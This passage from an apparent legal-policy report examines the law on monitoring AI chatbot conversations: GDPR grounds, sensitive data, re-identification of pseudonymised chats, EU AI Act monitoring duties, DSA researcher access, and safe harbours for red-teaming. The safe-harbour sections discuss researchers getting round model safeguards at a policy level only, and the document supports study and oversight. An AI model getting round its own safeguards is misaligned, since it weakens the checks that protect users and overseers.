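Every use of personal data needs one of the six grounds listed in Article 6. Consent is a poor fit for the agency because customers can refuse or later withdraw it, which would leave gaps in the log. Another ground covers whatever is necessary to perform a contract. The agency can rely on it to move the customer's flight, but not easily to study her chat the next morning, since it can move the flight without studying the chat.

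That leaves legitimate interests, which has a three-part test. The agency must have a lawful interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the customer's interests must not outweigh it.

The interest is easy to establish because the agency may be held liable for false promises, as Air Canada was, and customers benefit if the agency catches such promises early.

Necessity depends on how much the agency sends. If 600 of its 10,000 monthly chats mention refunds, it does not need to send all 10,000 to Chicago to find invented refund rules. Software on its own server could pick out the 600, remove names and booking numbers, and send the rest of the text. If the agency also wants to catch invented rules about baggage or visas, it can justify sending more, but it should be able to explain why a sample would not be enough.

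The balance then depends on what the customer could reasonably expect and what might happen to her. She probably expects a travel agency to check its own assistant's work, but she would be less happy to learn that strangers had read about her father. The agency improves its case by telling her in advance, restricting who can open the chats and using the results only to correct the assistant. If it used the results to find customers desperate enough to pay a higher fare, it would very likely fail the balancing test. Even if the agency passes, a customer can object for reasons specific to her situation, and the agency must then stop using her chats unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

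The publisher in case E would probably fail at the balancing step, because users of a free VPN do not expect it to pass on their chatbot conversations.

### The father's illness

Article 9 prohibits the use of data about health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and some other sensitive matters unless a specific exception applies. Legitimate interests is not one of the exceptions, so the agency can pass the three-part test and still not be allowed to process the sentence about the hospital.

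One such sentence can make a whole log count as sensitive. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together Europe's national regulators. Its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) cite a ruling against Meta under which a dataset containing both sensitive and ordinary data counts as sensitive throughout, if nobody can process the parts separately.

The customer could give explicit consent for information about her own health, but not about her father's. Another exception, for legal claims, would let the agency keep a particular chat for a dispute but not read chats routinely.

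The agency's best argument comes from GC and Others, an earlier Court of Justice case. The court accepted that a search engine operator must respect the ban on processing sensitive data within the limits of its responsibilities, powers and capabilities. According to GRC Report's *EDPB Draws Sharper Lines Around Anonymous Data & AI Web Scraping*, the EDPB thinks this may be relevant when a company that copies web pages collects sensitive data only incidentally. The company must still take measures to avoid collecting such data, and the EDPB does not regard the judgment as a general exemption from Article 9.

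A chat log is a similar case, since the agency never asked about anyone's health. A very strict reading of Article 9 would also make it hard for any business to check how its staff answer customers' emails, which lawmakers can hardly have intended. But the article contains no exception for health data collected by accident, so the agency should filter out medical details before anything leaves its server and ask customers not to include them. A clinic that monitors a medical chatbot could not argue that it collected health data by accident, and would need an exception that fits health care or its patients' explicit consent.

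### Old logs, notices and deletion

If the agency tells customers from the start that it reviews chats for accuracy, the review is one of the purposes for which it collects them. If it decides to review chats only after collecting them, that is a new purpose, which the GDPR allows if it is compatible with the original one. The agency has to consider how closely the purposes are linked, the setting in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, how the new use could affect the people concerned and what safeguards it has. Checking last year's answers for invented refund rules is closely related to answering customers' questions and changes nothing for the customers, so it should usually pass, while selling those chats to an advertising company would not.

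Before a customer types anything, the agency must tell her who it is, why it uses her data and on what legal ground, who receives the data, whether the data leave the EU, how long it keeps them and what rights she has. The details can go on a page linked beside the chat window. The notice should mention the monitoring firm even if the firm gets no names. In the SRB case, the SRB had not told shareholders that their comments would go to Deloitte, and argued that Deloitte could not identify them. The court held that Deloitte's inability to identify them would not affect the duty to inform, which it assessed from the SRB's position at the time of collection.

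The father is entitled to a notice too, because the agency obtained his data from someone else. The agency is excused if informing him would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. It has no address for him, and searching for one would invade his privacy further. Even if excused, it must take steps to protect him, including publishing a general notice, for instance on its website.

The GDPR sets no fixed period for keeping chats, so the agency has to justify its own. It might delete the full log after 30 days, keep a flagged chat until any refund dispute is over, and then keep only the monthly error counts. The agency would find it hard to justify keeping everything in case a better monitor becomes available.

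If the firm's staff in Chicago can open the chats, the agency is transferring personal data abroad, even if the files stay on a server in Frankfurt. The EU–US Data Privacy Framework, a 2023 scheme that the EU's General Court upheld in September 2025, allows the transfer if the firm has certified its compliance. If it has not, the two companies can sign the European Commission's standard contract clauses, but the agency then has to assess whether American law would undermine them.

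Finally, the agency may need a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks that it completes before processing the data. The GDPR requires one when processing is likely to create a high risk, and always when it involves sensitive data on a large scale. In 2017, European regulators listed nine warning signs, such as systematic monitoring, vulnerable people and new technology, and advised that an assessment is usually necessary when two are present. An agency that uses software to read thousands of chats, some about illness, should complete one.

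### When the firm wants the chats for its own products

A monitoring firm that trains its own classifier on the agency's chats is going beyond the agency's instructions, so the GDPR treats it as a controller for that use. The firm needs its own lawful ground and its own exception under Article 9 for any sensitive data. It also has to inform the customers, with whom it has no direct contact. The agency needs a ground for giving the firm the chats for this purpose. Even customers who expected someone to check the assistant's answers may not have expected the firm to use their chats to build a product for other companies.

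Contracts often deal with this by letting the supplier use "anonymised" data to improve its services. This gives weaker protection than it appears to because, as the EDPB points out, anonymising personal data is itself a use of personal data. It therefore needs a lawful ground and, for sensitive data, an exception under Article 9. The ground for the original activity presumably covers anonymisation that is part of that activity and serves the same purposes, but the agency did not hire the firm to train a commercial classifier.

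The firm might describe its training as scientific research, which the GDPR regulates less strictly. The GDPR's preamble counts privately funded research and technological development as scientific research. But the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), which the Board adopted as a draft in April, limits the term to genuinely scientific work. The draft lists six indicative factors, and an organisation that does not meet them all has to justify the label. A firm that tests a new detection method and publishes the results might qualify, but ordinary product improvement probably would not.

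Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD (2026), recommends that before signing a contract for generative AI, organisations examine how the provider handles metadata, logs and telemetry, and whether it uses data for training or to improve its services. This advice applies equally to a company that monitors an AI system and one that supplies it.

### Codes in place of names

To pseudonymise data is to replace the direct identifiers, for example by swapping each customer's name for a number and keeping the key elsewhere. For years lawyers disagreed about whether such data remain personal for a recipient who has no key. The SRB ruling settled that this depends on the recipient, so the data may fall outside data protection law for a company that cannot realistically identify anybody. The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements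 and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR uses identical definitions.

Under the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation, replacing names with numbers does not by itself free a monitoring firm from the GDPR if the firm is a processor, meaning that it handles data on somebody else's behalf. A processor has to judge whether data are personal from the position of the party it works for, because otherwise a controller could escape its duties by outsourcing. The Board gives the example of a retailer that sends customer records to an agency for analysis. The retailer can identify the customers, so the records are personal data for both companies. By contrast, when a hospital sends coded patient records to an independent research institute that decides for itself how to use them, the institute judges from its own position whether they are personal data.

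The more independent the firm is, the better its chance of arguing that coded chats are not personal data in its hands, but its independence also makes it more dangerous to customers. In practice the argument will rarely succeed, because the text of a chat tends to identify people even after names are removed.

The EDPB proposes three tests for anonymous data. Nobody should be able to isolate one person's record by a unique combination of details, link it to information held elsewhere, or draw a specific and meaningful inference about the person from it. If the data fails a test, the holder has to analyse the risk further, but the data is not automatically personal.

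Chats do badly on the first test. The Board treats everything known to relate to one person as a single record, and warns that a larger record is more likely to be unique. The histories collected by Karnam and colleagues average about 460 conversations per donor. Someone who asks about a rare allergy, a town council election and her daughter's clarinet exam may be the only person in the country to whom all three apply, even if none of her chats contains her name.

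Chats also do badly on the second test, because people discuss the same things elsewhere. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million web searches with numbers in place of its users' names. Reporters at the New York Times soon identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from her searches about her town and people who shared her surname. Language models have made this kind of identification much easier. In January 2026 the researcher Tianshi Li used ordinary models with web search on 24 interviews that scientists had given to an AI interviewer. Anthropic had published the interviews after removing identifying details. Li linked six of them to particular scientific papers, and so to the papers' authors.

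Scientists who describe their published work are easier to identify than most people, so the share of holidaymakers who could be identified this way is probably less than a quarter. But under the EDPB's draft, a dataset is anonymous only if the chance of identification is insignificant for each person in it. If some people remain identifiable and the holder does not treat their records separately, the GDPR applies to the whole dataset.

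A promise not to identify anyone helps only a little. The EDPB does not regard a contractual ban as equivalent to a legal prohibition, since the parties can change or ignore it, and wants such bans to supplement technical measures. The Board is also wary of the argument that a recipient has no motive to identify people, because motives change and identification can happen by accident. Its consultation ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy (2026), so the final version may differ. For now, the travel agency should treat chats without names as personal data and describe only its totals, such as "three invented refund rules in a hundred chats", as anonymous.

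### Donated chats

The research group in case C relies on its donors' right of access. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of the personal data that a company holds about them, normally within a month and free of charge. A separate right to data portability lets them have data in a machine-readable format and, where technically feasible, sent straight to another organisation. That would be convenient for researchers, but the right covers only data the person has "provided". This clearly includes a user's prompts but may not include the model's replies. Access is therefore the better route to a whole conversation, although a company could argue that replies unrelated to the donor are not the donor's personal data.

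Donors can exercise these rights without the developer's permission and for purposes unrelated to data protection. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a patient could demand a free copy of his dental records without giving reasons, even though he wanted them for a malpractice claim. OpenAI could refuse a request that was manifestly unfounded or excessive, and could withhold material to protect other people's rights or its own trade secrets. These limited grounds are the closest the GDPR comes to giving a developer a veto, and the developer has them because it holds the data.

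Once the file arrives, the research group is a controller. It could ask donors for consent. Under the EDPB's draft research guidelines, a group that does not yet know every question it will study may ask donors to consent to an area of research, such as how people use chatbots for medical advice, provided that it follows ethical standards and adds safeguards to make up for the vagueness. Alternatively, it can ask donors for consent to each new project. Both public and private bodies may instead rely on a task in the public interest, if a law covers their work, or on legitimate interests, where the Board gives genuine research considerable weight.

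Researchers can also use chats collected for another purpose. If the travel agency offered its old logs to a university, the GDPR would presume that research was compatible with the original purpose. In a factsheet on the draft, the EDPB (2026) stresses that the researchers would still need a lawful ground and appropriate safeguards. The researchers may keep the data longer than the agency could, and may refuse to erase a person's data if erasing it would seriously impair the research.

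The people whom donors mention are the hardest part of case C. A donor can agree to share her own worries about her father's operation, but information about the operation is his health data. The group can probably avoid notifying these people individually, since it has no way to reach them and the GDPR has an exception suited to research. Article 9, which covers sensitive data, is harder to satisfy. According to the EDPB, researchers can use such data without explicit consent if EU or national law authorises it with suitable protections. Germany has such a law, which requires the interest in the research to substantially outweigh the person's interests. In a country without one, the group would need explicit consent from people it cannot identify and should not try to identify.

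The monitor's safest course is to have information about third parties removed before it receives any data. Software on the donor's computer could flag names and medical terms and let her remove whole conversations, much as the Character.AI study let donors remove passages. But researchers who study how users seek help with family illness would lose the chats that interest them most. They would do better to work under a law like Germany's, with a secure computer system on which approved researchers can read the chats but not copy them.

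### Employees

Employers have good reasons to look at what their staff type into chatbots. Alston & Bird report that the Dutch regulator received several breach notifications after employees shared personal data with chatbots. An employee at a medical practice entered patients' medical data against the employer's instructions, and an employee at a telecoms company entered a file with customers' addresses.

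Employers should not rely on consent for this kind of monitoring. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and an employee who fears for her job cannot easily refuse. European regulators have long considered employees' consent invalid in most cases for that reason. A private employer will usually rely on legitimate interests, subject to any special national rules on employment.

The best available example of how a regulator handles the problem comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's institutions and brought the SRB appeal. Its staff can use GPT@EC, a chat service that the European Commission runs with models from several companies. In a notice to staff, the EDPS (2026) names itself as controller for their use of the models. The Commission's IT department is a processor for that purpose and a separate controller for others, which include security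 and billing according to the Commission's record. Microsoft, Mistral and Amazon are processors.

A program called the AI Safety Scanner checks every prompt and reply for abusive or harmful content as it passes. The Commission runs the scanner on its own premises and also uses it for cloud models, because it has had the cloud provider's own abuse monitoring switched off. The contracts also restrict the cloud companies' access to prompts and replies. The EDPS relies on its public task as the legal basis, not on its employees' consent.

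The audit log contains the whole exchange, the scanner's result, and the employee's ID, email address and IP address. The Commission keeps log files for a year. The chats in the log are encrypted, and even system administrators cannot read them. The EDPS may nevertheless request information from the Commission for disciplinary proceedings, and the notice does not make clear who could decrypt a chat for that purpose. Private employers could copy most of this, including the plain list of what the log holds, but they would need a different legal ground because the Commission's is available only to public bodies.

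The monitor has to notify people before monitoring them. In Bărbulescu v. Romania (2017), the European Court of Human Rights heard the case of an engineer whose employer had read his private messages on an account meant for clients. The court found that Romania had failed to protect his privacy, partly because its courts had not established whether he knew in advance how closely his employer would monitor him. An employer that exports full conversations from ChatGPT Enterprise therefore takes a risk if its policy says only "we may monitor IT systems". The policy should tell employees that an administrator can read their chats.

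Some countries also give staff representatives a say. In Germany a works council, the elected body that represents employees, must agree before an employer introduces technology that can monitor behaviour or performance. In January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg refused to stop a company letting staff use ChatGPT through private accounts, largely because the employer could not see what they typed. An employer that collects the transcripts could not make that argument.

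How an employer acts on a monitor's findings matters as much as how it collects the text. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, recounts a case in which Uber deactivated four drivers after its systems flagged suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not shown meaningful human involvement. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the result. An employer whose software flags a chat as a leak of trade secrets should let the employee explain it and leave the decision to a manager who can overrule the software.

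### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, in November 2025. None of its changes to the rules described above had become law by late 2026. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed its position on 21 October. Talks on a final text could begin only once the European Parliament also had a position, and Parliament was still discussing the package in mid-November.

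The Commission had wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council decided to keep the existing definition and add a provision on pseudonymised data. In *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*, Tar (2026) described a September draft under which such data would not be personal for an organisation that cannot identify the individual. The draft is close to what the Court of Justice has already decided, so it might change little for a monitoring firm, particularly one that works as a processor.

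Another amendment, the Council's provision on legitimate interests for AI, could change more. The privacy campaign group noyb, founded by Max Schrems, says in its commentary *AI* that the provision would make almost any use of personal data lawful if it happens "in the context of AI". This is an opponent's reading, and the text also refers to people's right to object. If noyb is right, customers would have less protection from monitors as well as from developers. The provision would benefit a firm that wants to train its classifier on clients' chats, and perhaps any monitor that uses a language model to read them.

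Researchers have more to lose from the proposal on access. Turki explains that it could restrict requests made for purposes other than data protection, such as gathering evidence for an employment dispute. Researchers at the European Trade Union Institute applied the amendments to past cases, including one in which Uber drivers used access requests to learn how the company's algorithms treated them. They concluded that such cases would become harder to win. A person who requests her ChatGPT history to give it to a university also has a purpose other than data protection. Unless lawmakers protect research, OpenAI might be able to refuse her, which would give developers some control over case C that they lack today. Developers could still choose to offer an export button.

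### Britain and California

Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, so the analysis of case B is much the same there. Lyall reports in *AI privacy risks put users and small firms on notice* that the British regulator considers text entered into generative AI may be personal data, even when the user thinks it trivial or anonymised. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations skip the balancing step for a short list of purposes, such as preventing crime, but checking a chatbot's refund advice is not one of them. The Act also gives people a statutory right to complain, which took effect in June 2026, according to Ius Laboris' *Data Privacy Update, May 2026* (2026). The agency would need a way to receive British customers' complaints about its monitoring.

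Unlike the GDPR, California's Consumer Privacy Act does not require businesses to have a lawful ground before they collect personal data. It applies only to larger businesses and to those that deal heavily in personal data. They must give notice, let people see and delete their data, and let them opt out of its sale. Both customers and employees have these rights. The Act protects California residents who are natural persons, so it gives a developer no more right to object than the GDPR does.

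California also allows more reuse of data than the GDPR does. Under the state's regulations, a service provider may use a client's data internally to improve its services, as long as it does not use the data to perform services for anyone else. A monitoring firm could therefore study the travel agency's chats to make its fault detector more accurate, whereas under the GDPR it would need a new lawful ground. But the firm would then be using the conversations for its own benefit, which is what wiretap plaintiffs in California try to show a vendor is capable of doing.

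## Laws that require or protect outside observation

Contract, secrecy, wiretap and data protection law mostly limit what a monitor may do, but some newer rules help monitors. The travel agency is free to read its own log, but no law requires it to do so or requires Anthropic to help. A supermarket chain that ranks job applicants with AI will soon have a duty to monitor how the system behaves. A university researcher may have a right to demand data from OpenAI, and someone who tests a chatbot's safeguards may be protected from a lawsuit or an account ban. A monitor can have one of these without the others, so the supermarket could have a duty to monitor its system but no right to the data it needs to do this well.

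### The duty to monitor high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act imposes monitoring duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, those purposes include employment, education, law enforcement, migration, access to essential services and the administration of justice. An assistant that books flights is not high-risk, so the travel agency has none of these duties.

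The Act divides the duties between a system's "provider" and its "deployer". The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. The provider need not be the company that trained the model. If a recruitment-software firm builds a screening tool on Claude and sells it to the supermarket, the firm is the provider, the supermarket is the deployer and Anthropic supplies a component. If the supermarket builds the tool itself, it is both provider and deployer.

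The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires the supermarket to monitor the tool according to the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee it. Suppose the supermarket notices that the tool ranks women lower if they have taken a career break. If it has reason to think using the tool as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the tool and alert the provider or distributor and the national authority. If it identifies a serious incident, it must tell the provider immediately, and then the authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

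The supermarket must also keep the logs that the system generates automatically for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. It could not delete everything after 30 days, as the travel agency might. But the Act does not require these logs to contain every prompt and reply. A list of times, applicant numbers and scores might be enough to comply, and a monitor would then have no text to read.

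The EU AI Act requires employers to tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. They must also tell job applicants if the system helps to make decisions about them. The Act does not require their consent, but employers must still give the separate notice about monitoring that data protection law requires.

The provider also has monitoring duties under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, which requires it to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime to check that the system still complies with the Act. Some of that data may come from deployers, so the recruitment firm has a reason to want its customers to keep good records.

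Article 73 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act gives the provider up to 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it. The limit is 10 days if somebody has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate. Until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule binds the recruitment firm but not, on its face, Anthropic, which might change the model underneath the tool in the meantime. The supermarket's stored transcripts could then be the best evidence of how the tool had behaved.

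### When the duties begin

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems, including all of the deployer's duties in Article 26.

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor, keep logs, report incidents, inform workers (Article 26) | Deployer | 2 December 2027 for purposes in Annex III, such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
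| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Provider | 2 August 2026, but with little practical effect yet |
| Reports of serious incidents (Article 73) | Provider | 2 August 2026, but with little practical effect yet |

The provider's duties apply earlier because they are in a chapter of the Act that the amendments did not postpone. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, therefore treats them as already binding on providers of AI in some regulated products in its entry *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems*.

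However, it is unclear what these providers must do now. Neither the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk nor the requirements that providers are supposed to check their systems against apply yet. The amended Act exempts systems that are on the market before the high-risk rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore be exempt from both sets of duties for years. If a system is intended for use by public authorities, its provider and deployers must comply by August 2030 regardless. The Act does not specify whether replacing the model inside a tool counts as a significant design change.

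The Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on post-market monitoring, including a template for the provider's plan. When the Future of Privacy Forum wrote its timeline in summer 2026, the Commission had not finished its guidance on serious incidents either.

One of the amendments already helps monitors. Since 27 July 2026, providers and deployers of any AI system have been allowed to use sensitive personal data when strictly necessary to detect and correct certain harmful biases. The supermarket could use data on applicants' ethnic origin to check whether its tool treats some groups worse, which Article 9 of the GDPR might otherwise have prevented. But it may do so only if other data would not be good enough, and it must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. It also must not give "other parties" access to the data, which seems to rule out hiring an outside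 monitoring firm for this work.

### Can a developer refuse what the law requires?

A private contract cannot forbid what a statute requires, so a deployer with a legal duty to monitor does not need the developer's permission for the monitoring that the law requires. If a developer's terms barred the supermarket from examining its tool's outputs at all, a European court would probably not enforce them against monitoring required by Article 26.

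However, the supermarket has to monitor the tool only if it uses it, and could also comply by going back to reading applications by hand. The duty therefore does not oblige any developer to supply a model on terms that make monitoring easy. It also does not entitle the supermarket to records that somebody else holds, because the supermarket must keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control".

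The provider also influences how much monitoring the duty covers, because it writes the instructions. If the instructions tell the supermarket to check a sample of rankings every month, Article 26 gives the supermarket little support for trying to reconstruct the model's hidden reasoning. The supermarket may still do more than the instructions require, but it would then be relying, like the travel agency, on its general freedom to study its own records.

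OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms don't forbid customers to read their own records, so conflicts with the Act are more likely to be practical. For example, an employer that depended on the 30-day logs in the ChatGPT Enterprise export would have to copy them to its own storage every month to meet a six-month requirement. (An employer that uses ordinary ChatGPT to rank applicants may also become the provider of a high-risk system, because it has changed the purpose of a general tool.)

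If the developer's terms make proper monitoring impossible, the deployer can negotiate, keep its own copy of the text, change supplier or stop using the system. If it carries on without proper monitoring, it is liable for breaching Article 26, even if the developer's terms caused the problem. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for most large companies, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

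The recruitment firm has a stronger claim to Anthropic's help than the supermarket does. Article 25(4) of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply. Since the 2026 amendments, breaches of this rule can lead to fines. But the firm and Anthropic still have to negotiate the details, and Anthropic could avoid this requirement by refusing to supply its model for high-risk uses.

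### Who can demand data

Regulators have the strongest rights of access. The amended AI Act makes the European Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems, such as ChatGPT, whose provider also developed the underlying model. The Office can order a company to give it access to a system, explain how it works and preserve relevant data. It can also appoint independent experts to help, and impose daily penalties on a company that refuses to cooperate. Researchers cannot use these powers themselves, although the Office could appoint them as experts.

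Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a right of their own. It covers online platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, generally those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* reports that it was the first generative AI service to come under these rules, so Claude was not covered at that point.

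The right does not yet apply to ChatGPT. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) gave the deadline as the end of November, but the Commission's date is more reliable.

Article 40 gives researchers two routes to data. Under Article 40(4), researchers vetted by a regulator can request data to study "systemic risks", such as threats to elections, public health or children, or to assess what the company does about them. They must belong to a research organisation and be independent of commercial interests, so a monitoring firm could not use this route to improve its product. A request for ChatGPT data would go through the Irish regulator. OpenAI could ask for changes if it did not have the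 data, or if handing it over would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, but the regulator would decide.

Under Article 40(12), other researchers, including those at non-profit groups, can get data publicly accessible on the service. Such data is useful for studying a social network, where people post in public, but most ChatGPT conversations are private. To learn what ChatGPT tells people, researchers would probably need vetted access.

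It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that OpenAI's figure of about 159 million monthly EU users refers to its search function, whereas many conversations involve no web search. They think the chat function is arguably a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, which would let researchers request data about it too. If that argument fails, researchers might be able to get data on how ChatGPT chooses its news sources but not on how it answers someone who writes about suicide without triggering a search.

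Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the non-profit group AlgorithmWatch is using vetted access under Article 40 to study AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries in Google's search results. The group wants to know whether the summaries threaten media pluralism by taking visitors away from news sites.

Researchers who have a right to data may not get it promptly. In October 2025 the Commission announced preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok over researchers' access to data, and commissioner Henna Virkkunen said four platforms had received such findings (EU Reporter, 2025). That December the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. OpenAI may prove more cooperative, but researchers should expect disputes over privacy and trade secrets. With access, they could obtain a broader sample of conversations than the research group in case C, whose sample depends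 on who chooses to donate.

### The safe harbour proposal of 2024

A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from lawsuits or account bans. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (March 2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies to offer one for evaluation and red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults. They reviewed the policies of seven companies (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Cohere, Inflection and Midjourney) and concluded that leading companies' terms prohibited independent research into most of the sensitive flaws.

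Under the legal part of the proposal, companies would not take legal action against good-faith research that followed their rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. Under the technical part, they would not suspend researchers' accounts. A company could let trusted universities or non-profits decide which accounts deserved protection, or could give researchers a transparent way to appeal against a suspension.

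Longpre and his co-authors wanted both protections because a promise not to sue does little for a researcher who has lost access to the model. They reported that companies had suspended researchers without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. They also described researchers who delayed publication, or who studied harmless attacks because they might lose their accounts for studying dangerous ones. This part of their evidence came from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so it shows that people who test models for a living had this worry, but not how much research it prevented.

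The proposal argued that the access programmes some companies already ran for selected researchers did not solve the problem, because they let a company favour people it knew or agreed with, and applicants without connections might never hear back.

### What companies and lawmakers have done since

Companies have done more to protect people who look for security flaws than to protect people who study other faults. OpenAI invites good-faith hackers to report vulnerabilities and pays rewards for them. In August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to invited researchers who found ways round its models' safeguards. These programmes cover flaws that the company wants to hear about, and may not help a researcher who suspects, for example, that a model gives worse medical advice to women.

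The closest thing to the 2024 proposal is a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI research, launched in January by HackerOne (2026), a company that runs reward programmes for finding flaws. Organisations can adopt it to authorise testing and give researchers legal protection. CyberScoop reports that it covers unintended behaviour as well as conventional security, and builds on the US Justice Department's 2022 decision not to prosecute good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The safe harbour binds only the organisations that adopt it. If the travel agency did so, a tester would have its permission to attack the booking assistant, but Anthropic could still close the tester's account.

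The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, contains a broader promise. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models. They also agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against those evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results, if the evaluators follow certain rules. These commitments resemble both halves of the 2024 proposal. But signing is voluntary, the chapter covers only the models with the greatest risks, and developers set the criteria for choosing evaluators.

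Legislators have otherwise done little for outside researchers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) pointed out that Congress had encouraged protections for security research but not yet for AI safety research. California's 2025 law on advanced AI protects certain employees who report serious dangers, but not outsiders who discover them. The EU's 2026 amendments contain a very narrow protection. From 2 December 2026, they ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, but the preamble accepts that testers may legitimately use a system to check whether it complies, where national law provides a defence.

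In October 2024 the US Copyright Office refused to recommend an exemption for research on generative AI. Every three years the Office considers requests for exemptions from the ban on bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works, the law that Google tried to use against SerpApi. Supporters wanted this exemption to protect researchers who get round a model's safeguards to study problems such as bias. The Office accepted that the research was important but thought the harms to researchers came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from the ban. An exemption would not have stopped a company from closing a researcher's account. The Office suggested that Congress or other agencies might be better placed to act.

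The refusal left testers unsure whether persuading a model to ignore its safeguards counts as bypassing a technical protection, but it did not make AI research illegal.

### Would a safe harbour protect misuse?

The main objection to a safe harbour is that bad actors would claim to be researchers, and a developer cannot tell the two groups apart by their prompts. A developer that has promised not to suspend researchers may hesitate to suspend someone who repeatedly asks for help with a nerve agent.

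Longpre and colleagues argued that companies could protect research without making misuse easier. A legal safe harbour covers only people who follow the disclosure rules, and a court can examine their conduct afterwards. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* excludes research that is not in good faith, such as research done for extortion. Criminals also gain little from a promise not to sue, since they do not usually publish their methods under their own names.

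This answer works well for lawsuits but less well for account bans. A dangerous output does the same harm whether a researcher or a criminal leaks it, and a court may examine the motives too late to prevent that harm. Vetting researchers in advance would reduce the risk, but it would also exclude some of the independent researchers the proposal was meant to help. A reasonable compromise would be to require vetting only for the most dangerous subjects and offer everyone else a quick appeal, so that someone testing whether a chatbot invents refund rules, for example, would not need a university to vouch for her.

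### What a passive reader needs

The misuse objection hardly applies to someone who only reads an existing log, but most of these protections are also much less useful to her. She doesn't bypass any safeguards, so the copyright exemption would not have helped her, and she doesn't need access to the developer's computers. If she works from a copy of the travel agency's log, she may not have an account that the developer could suspend to stop her.

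The agency and each donor in case C do have accounts, which a developer that dislikes the findings could suspend. The developer could also accuse a donor of using a forbidden extension to copy her chats. The monitor may also be sued over what she publishes, as the Center for Countering Digital Hate was. Passive monitoring therefore needs a promise that developers will not punish customers for sharing their own records, or monitors for publishing what they find in them.

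Existing safe harbours do not clearly protect people who give researchers their own chat histories. The Justice Department defines good-faith research as accessing a computer to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. Longpre and colleagues extended the idea to other unwanted behaviour, but they still had in mind people who try to provoke it. A student who downloads her ChatGPT history and gives it to a university is not testing anything, so a safe harbour written for testers might not protect her account.

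## What a record of inputs and outputs can establish

A monitor with a lawful copy of the text can use it as evidence of what the model did, how often it does it and whether that rate has changed. The travel agency might find that its assistant invented a refund rule for one customer, that it does so in about three chats out of a hundred, or that it does so more often than last month.

A single transcript can show that a fault occurred, however rare it is. An example is a chat in which the assistant told a customer that she had 90 days to claim a refund when the agency's policy allows 30. The agency should still read the whole exchange, including the system prompt and the tool results, because the assistant may have repeated a mistake from the refund database. It is harder to establish how often a fault occurs or whether the assistant's behavior has changed, because these questions usually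 concern many chats that nobody has read.

### How often a fault occurs

Suppose the agency reads 3,000 transcripts and finds no invented refund rule. The true rate need not be zero. If each chat independently has a probability p of containing the fault, the chance of seeing none in n chats is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, the agency sets that chance at 5% and solves for p:

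(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 3,000 transcripts, p is about 0.1%, so the agency can say with 95% confidence that the fault occurs in fewer than one chat in a thousand. To lower the bound to one in a million, it would need three million clean transcripts.

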